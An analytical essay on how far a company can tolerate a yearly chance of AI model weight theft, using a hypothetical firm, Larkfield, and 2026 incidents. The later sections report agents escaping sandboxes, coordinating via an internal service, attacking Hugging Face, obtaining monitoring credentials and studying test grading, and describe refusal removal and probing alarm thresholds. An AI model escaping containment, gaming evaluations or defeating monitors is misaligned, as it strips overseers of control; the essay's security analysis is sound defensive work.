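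Narrow reporting duties spare companies from filing many reports on minor intrusions and reduce the risk that a leaked report helps the next thief. But California and New York already keep the reports confidential. California exempts them from public records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, with New York following in 2028. A confidential report of a harmless-looking theft would reveal little to attackers and would be especially valuable data.

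Other reporting duties may cover part of the gap. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material to investors. Both duties depend on the company noticing the theft.

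Better reporting would help somewhat. If it raised the share of thefts that become known from a quarter to a half, the 18 clean company-years would rule out rates above 31% instead of 61%. Reports of access events would help more, because these events are much more common than thefts and would show how often attackers try.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

Many risk analysts prefer a rough estimate to none, partly because others can check a number for mistakes. Two assessors who both call Larkfield's yearly risk "low" may never discover that they disagree. If one instead puts it at 3% and the other at 15%, they can compare their assumptions and may find that they differ only on how often states attack.

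Rough numbers are particularly useful for comparing safeguards. Suppose that 50 of Larkfield's employees can copy the weights, and nobody knows whether each has a 0.1% or a 1% chance per year of selling a copy. The yearly risk from all 50 is about 5% at the lower rate and 40% at the higher one. If Larkfield cuts the number with access to ten, the risk falls to about 1% or 10%. The managers still don't know their risk, but they know the change would cut it to about a fifth or a quarter of its current level, which may be enough to decide whether the change is worth the inconvenience.

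The case against numerical estimates is strongest when somebody uses them to show that a company is safe enough. Suppose Larkfield publishes an estimate that its chance of theft is 1% a year, and the true chance is 10%. It still has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a theft. If only a quarter of thefts become known, there is an 88% chance that nobody outside the company learns of one over those five years. The estimate would then appear to have been right, although the assessors would have had no more feedback than if they had guessed, and the board might relax other precautions because of it.

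The range also tends to disappear as the estimate moves up the organisation. An assessor may write "1% to 20%, most likely 4%", and a summary for the board may keep only the 4%. The 20% matters more for a decision about whether to train a more dangerous model, because the expected harm is five times as large as at 4%.

Both arguments are largely right, but they apply to different uses of an estimate. Rough estimates work well enough for ranking a company's safeguards, since an error that affects every option equally does not change the order. They are a poor way to prove that the company has met a strict limit, because at present no incident record, expert score or staged attack can distinguish a 1% yearly chance of theft by a capable state from a 10% chance.

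A regulator who receives a claim of 1% should therefore treat it as the opinion of the people who made it, ask for the top of their range, and look for the parts that somebody has measured. For Larkfield, these would include the share of smuggled dummy files that its alarms caught and the number of people who can copy the weights. If the company cannot supply even these, the regulator learns more from that failure than from the 1% estimate.

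## Can the harm of a theft be limited afterwards?

If nobody can tell whether a company's yearly chance of theft is 1% or 10%, preparing for a theft may be more useful than arguing about the number. Some people even expect that any capable state will succeed if it makes a serious effort, and they would put the money into limiting the damage.

Whether that would work affects how high a tolerated rate can be. In the earlier example, Larkfield could accept a 5% yearly chance of theft because one theft in ten would lead to a disaster. If a good response cut that to one in twenty, Larkfield could accept a 10% yearly chance with the same risk of disaster.

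### The view that states will succeed

Brundage half-jokingly calls people who hold this view "security doomers", and he set out their case before answering it. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although Iran guarded it very closely. An AI company depends on hardware, code and data from many suppliers, and its systems change constantly. It also has rivals a few months behind, so it cannot accept a measure that halves the speed of its research. People who hold this view conclude that a company that tries to keep a superpower out will lose its lead and probably its weights. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also considered such security implausible, proposed that rival states deter each other instead.

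Brundage, writing soon after GPT-4.5's release in early 2025, replied that companies can aim to make stealing the weights much more expensive than training an equivalent model. The Stuxnet attack on Natanz reportedly cost about $1 billion, and he expected training runs to cost more than that soon. He pointed out that armed forces guard nuclear weapons closely and still keep them ready for use, so strong protection need not make something unusable. Governments could pay for chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs, though these chips did not yet work at the scale of a commercial service. They could also fund free software that lets staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it, so companies would not each have to build their own.

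His comparison with training costs works best for a thief who wants to save money. A state that cannot train an equal model this year at any price may pay far more than the training cost to get one now. Still, the reply shows a weakness in the doomers' case. Even if a state would eventually succeed, a defence that delays it by a year is worth having if the model loses most of its value in that year.

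### What different thieves gain and need

A thief needs computing power to run the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, vLLM, a popular program for running models, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run Kimi K3. Mozilla lists 64 or more chips for serving it to many users. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top. A thief with one chip would therefore get little from a stolen frontier model without shrinking it drastically.

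A criminal group could rent the chips to run a stolen model, but it can already download good hacking tools for free. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The smaller one, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. A group with that tool would gain from a theft only the stronger model's extra capabilities, plus whatever it could get by selling the copy or demanding a ransom. A sale is probably the worse outcome, since the buyer might be a state.

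States such as China have the chips, the engineers and the patience to use a stolen model in secret. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A theft would save China roughly that much time, or more if the model is unreleased. The estimate covers only models that Epoch AI could measure. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China may well have much better ones in private. A state also has a reason not to publish its copy, because the company would then learn of the theft and the state would lose its access to the company's systems.

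A rival company already has the staff and hardware, so it would need the least extra effort to use the weights. It could use them to generate unlimited training answers, and the victim would have no accounts to close. Brundage thought that distillation through the ordinary service would sometimes fall short, for example when the copier needs the base model, the version before the developer's final rounds of training. Selling the stolen model openly would be harder for the rival. Larkfield could train its model to give a peculiar answer to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspected copy. Retraining might erase the answer, and the evidence would be of little use in a country whose courts would not act on it.

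### How fast open models catch up

Some people argue that the harm fades because anyone can soon download a model as good as the stolen one. For general ability, the measurements mostly support this. The best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In September, Mozilla, an advocate of open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared models on one fixed index and found that most open models were two to six months behind when released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of Raschka's analysis.

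Hacking skill has taken somewhat longer to spread. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

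Some of these figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* put the historical lag at six to 18 months. The amount of progress in a month also varies. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 about six months behind but added that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI's four-month gap equalled eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

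All these gaps are measured from the day a closed model appeared, but a thief may take it earlier. Suppose Larkfield tests and uses a new model for three months before selling access. Suppose also that a stolen copy's value to the thief at any time is proportional to its lead over the best free model, and that free models catch up at a steady pace. If they draw level *L* months after the model is completed, a theft *t* months after completion gives the thief (1 − *t*/*L*)² of the advantage of stealing it on the day of completion. The fraction is squared because a late thief gets a smaller lead and also keeps it for less time.

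| When open models match the model | Theft on completion | 3 months later, on release | 6 months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months after release | 100% | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| 7 months after release | 100% | 49% | 16% | 0% |
| 10 months after release | 100% | 59% | 29% | Under 1% |

For an ordinary model, then, half or more of the advantage may be gone by about the time customers first see the model, and nearly all of it within a year. Larkfield could reasonably accept a higher chance of theft for last year's model than for one it has just finished. The table also strengthens the case for limits on outgoing data, because a cap that stretches the copying to a year leaves the thief with a model hardly better than one anyone can download for free.

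The table measures only the *extra* harm from the theft, which falls as everybody else gets the same abilities. A ransomware gang can do as much damage with a stolen model after a year as it could at first, but by then other gangs can do it too. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are, since a model that can run a cyberattack unaided is a threat even if an American one is better. A hospital preparing its defences should likewise look at what attackers' models can do. A board deciding how much to spend on preventing one theft should look at the extra harm, provided that it does not count on rivals being careless.

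### Harm that outlasts the lead

The clearest case in which harm can last after open models catch up is the theft of a model that speeds up AI research. Suppose a state laboratory steals one that doubles its pace of research. After six months it has made a year's progress. Even if open models have caught up with the stolen copy by then, the laboratory keeps the six months it gained, and may have built a better model that speeds up its work further. The gain will be smaller if the laboratory lacks the chips to run the extra experiments. Pukar Hamal, the head of the software company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips.

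With hacking, a thief's lead fades, but some of the damage done in the meantime is permanent. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. According to *a year to fix security*, by the software developer jyn, two programmes in 2026, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, used frontier models to help companies, governments and others find and fix flaws before anyone could download a model with such abilities. On a test of writing attacks against the Chrome browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts. The open model GLM-5.3, released in August, succeeded in 50. Defenders therefore had about four months to prepare for attacks of that kind, and a thief who took Mythos in April would have had the same four months to attack them.

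Tests with longer attacks give a different estimate. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent steps, and the model completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that closed models began the same progression with GPT-5.2, about eight months earlier. AISI's simulated networks lack active defenders, so neither its results nor Irregular's show how much damage a thief would do to a well-guarded company.

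The measured gaps are not much help in judging the risk of biological weapons. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, so open models might take much longer to match a closed model's knowledge of dangerous biology. A group might also need years to turn that knowledge into a weapon, and governments cannot protect a population as quickly as a company can update a browser. So even a theft that gave only a few months' lead could contribute to a disaster long afterwards.

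Removing the refusals from a copied model is now routine. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, a technique called "abliteration", and found that it still performed most of its normal tasks. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open model has an abliterated version (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). A search for the word on the model-sharing site Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 results.

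When a model is stolen, losing the ability to monitor its users may matter more than losing its refusals. In autumn 2026 Anthropic said that it had found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and had banned and reported the accounts. Nobody would detect the same requests to a stolen copy. This harm also shrinks once an equally capable open model exists, because nobody can monitor that model's users either. But if the stolen model has rare biological abilities, an open equivalent may take years to appear.

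### What a response can still do

A company can respond only to a theft that it notices. The SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden for about 14 months, longer than any of the leads in the table. If Larkfield discovered a theft that late, it would learn a good deal about its security but could prevent little of the ordinary harm. If it noticed within days, it could warn the government, the makers of widely used software and the companies that rent out chips while the stolen copy was still most valuable.

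Larkfield could also give defenders access to the stolen model so that they could look for the same flaws as the thief, and it should arrange this before any theft. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the safeguards on Claude models blocked Hugging Face's investigators because their work was misclassified as an attack, and the company turned to open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, called such claims overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a hospital cannot change tactics within a week, as a ransomware crew can.

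Patching has its own weakness, because a fix shows where the flaw was. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But the code of a fix can become public before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A stolen model stronger than GLM-5.3 would presumably do this faster. After a known theft, software makers would have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which is easier for a browser that updates itself than for hospital equipment.

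Takedowns work better than their reputation suggests, at least against criminals. Since 2024, an international police campaign called Endgame has shut down many services that hackers rent to one another. Some soon returned, with the Bumblebee malware service back within five months, SystemBC within three and DanaBot within six, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Although the takedowns did not permanently end these businesses, similar disruption could still limit the harm from a stolen model. A gang that sells access to one has an advantage that lasts perhaps four to ten months, so if it lost its servers for three to six of them, it would lose much of the theft's value. Cloud companies could help by watching for the stolen file, because a gang that needs dozens of expensive chips will probably have to rent them.

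Larkfield should change its keys and passwords after any intrusion, but this mainly protects the next model. After a theft, it should also replace any keys and passwords that appeared in internal documents used to train the stolen model, since the model may repeat them to whoever runs it.

None of these steps can recall the stolen copy. A court order binds only people within the court's reach, and police can seize only servers they can find. A foreign intelligence service that runs the model on its own chips can ignore almost all of these measures, although faster patching may blunt some of its attacks. Planning for theft therefore works best against criminals, whom a competent company has a fair chance of keeping out anyway. It works least well against states, whose skill is the main argument for such planning.

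## When a tolerated rate becomes unsafe

A board that accepts a 1% yearly chance of model weight theft has usually considered one company, one model and the attackers it knows about. The same 1% can become dangerous if more companies hold such models, the models become more capable or attackers improve. Sometimes lowering the rate is enough to restore safety. But if the reasoning behind the rate has failed, a lower rate would be no more trustworthy.

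### Many small chances

Six companies that each guard frontier weights for five years make 30 company-years. If each accepts a 1% yearly chance of theft, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. If each accepts 5% a year, it is 79%. To limit the combined chance to 5%, each company would have to keep its yearly chance to about 0.17%.

| Yearly chance each company accepts | One company, five years | Six companies, five years | Six companies, ten years |
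|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | 0.8% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 45% |
| 2% | 10% | 45% | 70% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | 95% |

The columns for six companies matter most to the public, because a thief can share a single stolen copy without limit. No company can choose a safe rate alone. If five companies kept to 0.17% a year and the sixth accepted 5%, the chance of a theft within five years would be 26%, the same as if all six had accepted 1%. A regulator could set a total and divide it among the companies, but would have to divide it again whenever another company trained a comparable model.

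Correlated thefts could be worse than independent ones. If the six companies relied so heavily on the same software that either all of them or none lost their weights in a given year, a 1% yearly chance would give only a 5% chance of any theft over five years, but all six models would be stolen at once.

Risk adds up over attempts just as it does over years. If each operation has a 1% chance of success, 100 of them have a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep its yearly risk at 1% against 100 operations, a company would have to hold each one to about 0.01%. The warning sign is that a count such as the number of attempts in the logs, or of data centres with a copy of the weights, rises while the accepted rate stays the same.

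### When isolation fails

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can make thousands of attempts at theft, and they already run inside the systems of a company that tests them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, with some of their usual safeguards off. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI intended to cut off from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI described this as "a highly isolated environment", according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

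The agents were isolated except that they could install software through a service inside OpenAI's network, and they found ways to use that service to exchange messages and reach the internet. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

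The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to take weights. But the episode undermines several ways of estimating the chance that a person or an AI will steal them. Suppose Larkfield had judged that any one agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping, and then ran 20,000 agents. The chance of at least one escape would be 86%. Even that is too low if agents share discoveries, as OpenAI's did, because hundreds of others can then use the method one agent found.

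Hundreds of agents that start inside the company's network and cooperate for days also fit none of RAND's attacker classes well. The first draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no measures aimed specifically at models that act against their developer, although they note that many defences against states would help against such models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that an escaped model could copy itself to an outside server, along with the company's research code.

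Insider risk also changes when the insiders are copies of one AI model. If Larkfield learns that one of its 50 employees is dishonest, it learns little about the other 49. But 50 copies of one model have the same training, so if one will break a rule under certain conditions, the others probably will too.

OpenAI gave reasons to think the risk is manageable in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It reported that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the commercial product's instructions and controls. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running during the tests in question. The company found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

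The next incident came on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced security improvements in August. An agent that was supposed to have no live internet access sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. The queries were harmless, but OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training run was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The company paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

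The problem is not limited to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping a sandbox. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied models for that study. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay in their test environments.

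In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, predicted that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. This is a personal forecast, and the July agents made little effort to hide from people. But a tolerated rate for theft by outsiders doesn't cover such an operation. Finding any agent outside its sandbox, even on a trivial task, is reason to act, because it disproves the assumption that the sandbox holds.

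### Layers that fail together

RAND asked for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers are independent and an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all four at SL4 is 0.2^4, or 0.16%.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that defeats every layer at once, such as a stolen administrator password that works on all of them. The shared cause alone gives the attacker a 1% chance of success (5% of 20%), and adding layers cannot reduce it. Engineers use this calculation, called the beta-factor model, to estimate the reliability of backup systems in nuclear plants.

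| Layers | Chance of getting through all, if independent | If 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 4% | 4.6% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.0003% | 1.0% |

Doubling the layers from four to eight therefore gains about a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the shared causes gains about half a point. The 20% and 5% figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the shared part is larger than the product of the separate ones. Nearly all the benefit depends on the layers being independent, which is much harder for an inspector to establish than how many there are.

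In the July incident, one weak point in OpenAI's software service defeated two defenses. Agents used the service both to talk to one another and to reach the internet, bypassing the isolation between sandboxes and the barrier around them. Many of the tests also used the same login for the service. Agents later gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An attacker who can tamper with monitoring after breaking in has defeated both prevention and detection. OpenAI concluded that companies need independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack, and should never assume that any one of them is fully robust.

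Thiergart and colleagues would try to build in independence by passing links between secure sites through two encryption devices from different suppliers, following a US National Security Agency (NSA) rule. Using different suppliers helps less if both devices contain the same software component or have the same administrator.

The same weakness can also expose several companies at once. Security testers got into Anthropic's account on Slack, the workplace messaging service, through flaws in other companies' products. Zvi's *AI #192* notes that OpenAI relies mainly on Slack too. Slack doesn't hold weights, but staff messages may contain passwords or describe defences.

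Encryption is a larger shared dependency. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the NSA warned in December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the security of encryption, although US authorities called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. Foreign services may already be collecting encrypted data to read later. The encryption that protects stored files mostly doesn't rest on the mathematical problems in question, but the methods computers use to exchange keys and prove their identity often do. If those methods were broken, a spy who had recorded weights in transit from several companies might be able to read them all in the same month.

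Larkfield can look for shared causes by listing the administrators, suppliers, software and login system behind each layer and examining any name that appears more than once. Tests can reveal shared causes that the list misses. If four layers each fail 20% of the time, independently, the chance that all four fail together in two or more of 100 tests is only about 1%, so two such failures would be strong evidence that the layers share a weakness.

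### Attackers who learn the limit

Suppose a company doesn't cap outbound traffic but investigates any server that sends out more than 50 gigabytes a day. A thief who knows this can steal a 2-terabyte file in 41 days by sending 49 gigabytes a day. The company may have estimated from past incidents that the alarm catches nine thefts in ten, but those thieves didn't know the limit.

An intruder can find a company's alarm thresholds without a published policy by sending harmless files of increasing size and watching which ones draw a reaction. The company should therefore keep the thresholds secret and change them at random. A hardware cap on transfer speed doesn't need to be secret, because a thief who knows the cap still can't copy the file any faster.

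Attackers also switch routes when a defender closes one. After agents overloaded OpenAI's software service on 4 July, the company rebuilt it, cleared the agents' messages and blocked the flaws it had found. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem and resumed training, but that two days later agents were exchanging messages again by a completely different method. A count of incidents through the old route would have fallen to zero that week even though the agents were still exchanging messages.

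Attackers can also adapt by switching targets. Suppose a state mounts 60 operations over several years against six companies. An operation has a 1% chance of success against any of the first five and a 5% chance against the sixth. If the state spreads its operations evenly, the chance of at least one theft is 64%. If it learns which company is weakest and directs all 60 there, the chance is 95%, although no company's defences have changed.

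One sign that attackers are adapting is activity that bunches just below a limit. If the number of servers sending 40 to 50 gigabytes a day triples while the number above 50 stays the same, somebody may have found the 50-gigabyte limit. Another sign is a sudden drop in suspicious activity after a fix. A company should test this drop with its own staged attacks before lowering its estimate.

### An old number for a stronger model

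Larkfield's accepted probability of theft should fall as its models become more dangerous, as the earlier example of a fixed risk budget showed. But a board may review its figure only once a year, while the company trains several models between reviews.

Stealing a more capable model does more harm, and more thieves try to do it. Suppose Larkfield accepts a 2% yearly chance of losing a model whose theft would do $50 billion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Theft of its next model would do twice the harm, and that model would draw two serious theft operations a year instead of one. If each still has a 2% chance of success, the yearly chance of theft is nearly 4% and the expected loss is nearly $4 billion, though the chance listed in Larkfield's policy would still be 2%.

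The most important change may come when models begin to speed up AI research substantially. Anthropic told investors in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Zvi's *AI #193*. Transformer reported in the summer that OpenAI had raised the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A thief who took such a model could keep part of the research gain even after free models caught up.

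The information a board needs often exists before the board acts on it. Barry (2026) found in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one in July. By then, any theft estimate that treated AI as a minor help to attackers was out of date.

Giving the tolerated rate an expiry date, like those on Sweden's road safety targets, would help, but models can improve a great deal in a year. A company could instead choose tests in advance and let the rate lapse whenever a new model clearly outperforms the one the board set it for. No one could then train or store the new model under the old rate.

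### Traffic that outgrows the cap

The time needed to copy a model under a rate cap can shrink as the service grows and compression improves. At Larkfield's cap of 100 kilobits per second, copying a 2-terabyte model takes about five years. If the operations team raises the cap in several small steps to 400 kilobits per second to serve more customers, and researchers compress the model to a quarter of its size with little loss of quality, the copying time falls to 116 days.

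Nobody at Larkfield decided to accept that. Each increase in the cap looked modest, and the researchers who compressed the model were trying to save money on memory. The company could still truthfully report that it had hardware limits on outgoing data. Compression is particularly easy to miss because a thief can also compress the model, which shortens the copying time even if Larkfield keeps using the larger file.

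Larkfield can prevent this by keeping to a minimum copying time, say two years, and recalculating the cap every month, which would reveal the trend long before it became dangerous. If customers' traffic no longer fits under the cap, the company has to compress its answers, restrict the strongest model to internal use, or admit that the cap now serves only as an alarm and no longer prevents theft.

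### Late discovery

A company that tolerates contained intrusions assumes it will find them in time. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Under Larkfield's cap, an intruder who went unnoticed for 54 days could take at most 58 gigabytes, about 3% of a 2-terabyte file. Over an uncapped gigabit link, an intruder could take the whole file in about four and a half hours.

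Faster alarms are not enough by themselves. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring sent an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. But the automatic stop did not work, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that more than two hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. Mediafax puts the delay at about two and a half hours. In two and a half hours, a gigabit link can carry 1.1 terabytes, more than half of the file, while Larkfield's capped network would let out 113 megabytes.

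OpenAI also found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services and the monitoring system had rated the events as less serious than it should have. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes concluded that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had left the sandbox. A company that counted breaches this way would report too few.

Two measurements would warn a board that a tolerated rate is becoming unsafe. The first is how long each intrusion lasts, which should be a small fraction of the time needed to copy the weights. The second is the share of intrusions that outsiders noticed first. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. Since then OpenAI has expected staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can show within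 30 minutes that the alert is false. Larkfield could adopt the same rule and count every failure to meet it as a breach in itself.

### Drift

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after rubber seals in a booster rocket joint let hot gas escape. Engineers had first found damage to a seal after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made the next case easier to accept. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". By her account, most of the people involved were following the rules, and the accepted level of damage rose a little at a time.

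The same process can happen with a tolerated rate of access events. Suppose Larkfield's staff close an intrusion into the document server because it did no harm. The next one reaches a server that holds test results, and the reviewer closes it too because it is only slightly worse than the last. After a dozen such decisions, the staff may be tolerating intrusions one step from the weights, even though the written policy hasn't changed.

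OpenAI's handling of the early warnings looks similar from outside. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the software service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood what the messages meant, which is a different failure from getting used to them. Either way, the agents' unauthorised activity continued for weeks after somebody first noticed it.

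Former employees describe a longer decline in caution. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, staff raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Some former employees were not surprised. OpenAI said that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and states, and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. According to one person familiar with the matter, it had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

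Security can weaken through changes to systems as well as changes in people's behaviour. OpenAI's technical report warns that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open an unintended gap. It recommends that companies continuously attack their defences with their own AI agents to find out when a guarantee has lapsed.

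Starting from zero does not always prevent this, although supporters of zero would say it comes from allowing any breaches at all. Challenger's engineers had started from zero, since the design permitted no damage to the seals. The same thing happened with the shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003 after insulating foam struck its wing. The shuttle's design requirements did not permit foam to break off, yet investigators found that it had done so on more than 80% of the missions with usable pictures. OpenAI's tests also allowed the agents no internet access, but the run continued after the June alert.

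If the rule is zero breaches, people who want to continue after one have to call it something else, such as a maintenance problem or a false alarm. If the rule is a stated rate, they can also raise the rate or lower the estimate, but that at least leaves a figure that others can compare with last year's. A number can also make a bad decision look sound. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA managers argued that some of the shuttle's seals had a "safety factor" of three because they had worn only a third of the way to failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, objected that seals designed not to wear at all had no safety factor once they began to wear.

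Drift is therefore a reason to watch how a company makes exceptions, whichever policy it has. An outside assessor could judge the breaches that Larkfield accepted this year by the rules as staff understood them three years ago. If several would have led to a shutdown then, the standard has moved, even if each decision seemed reasonable when it was made.

### A lower number or none

If the calculation still holds and only its inputs have changed, a company can keep using a tolerated rate but lower it. For example, if the number of companies training frontier models rises from six to eight, keeping the five-year chance of any theft at 5% requires each company to lower its accepted annual risk from about 0.17% to 0.13%. A company can recalculate its limit in the same way if the harm from a theft doubles or a model shrinks. These changes are routine as long as somebody checks the inputs and has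 the authority to act on them.

A company should abandon its tolerated rate for a model when it no longer has evidence for one of the inputs to that rate. This happens when an agent escapes from a sandbox that was supposed to hold it, when one weakness defeats several layers of defense that the company had counted as independent, or when an intruder has gone unnoticed for longer than it would take to copy the weights. Larkfield's board might respond to any of these by cutting its accepted chance of theft from 2% to 0.5%, but it would have no more reason to believe the 0.5% figure than the 2% one.

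When a company abandons a tolerated rate, it applies a hard limit until it again has evidence to support the rate. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and all use of software tools for its most capable models, and said it would resume only after confirming the fix and letting testers attack the system again. It had already moved the weights of the model mainly responsible for the July attack into restricted storage. A company can limit such a shutdown to the models at risk and keep a tolerated rate for its older ones.

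These pauses are expensive, and the people who bear the cost will be tempted to claim that a tighter number can fix every failure. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Conditions written in advance should therefore determine when to abandon a rate, and someone who does not depend on the model's release should decide when to restore it.

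Restoring a tolerated rate requires new measurements. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's chance of escaping is below one in 10,000, Larkfield would need about 30,000 test runs without an escape. A large AI company can run that many tests, but the result applies only to that model, and only if agents behave in the test as they do at work. That second condition isn't safe to assume, because some of the July agents spent considerable effort working out how their test was graded. No comparable test exists for a foreign intelligence service. If a state defeats several of Larkfield's security layers at once, the company may have no sound basis for a new rate until the model is too old to be worth stealing.
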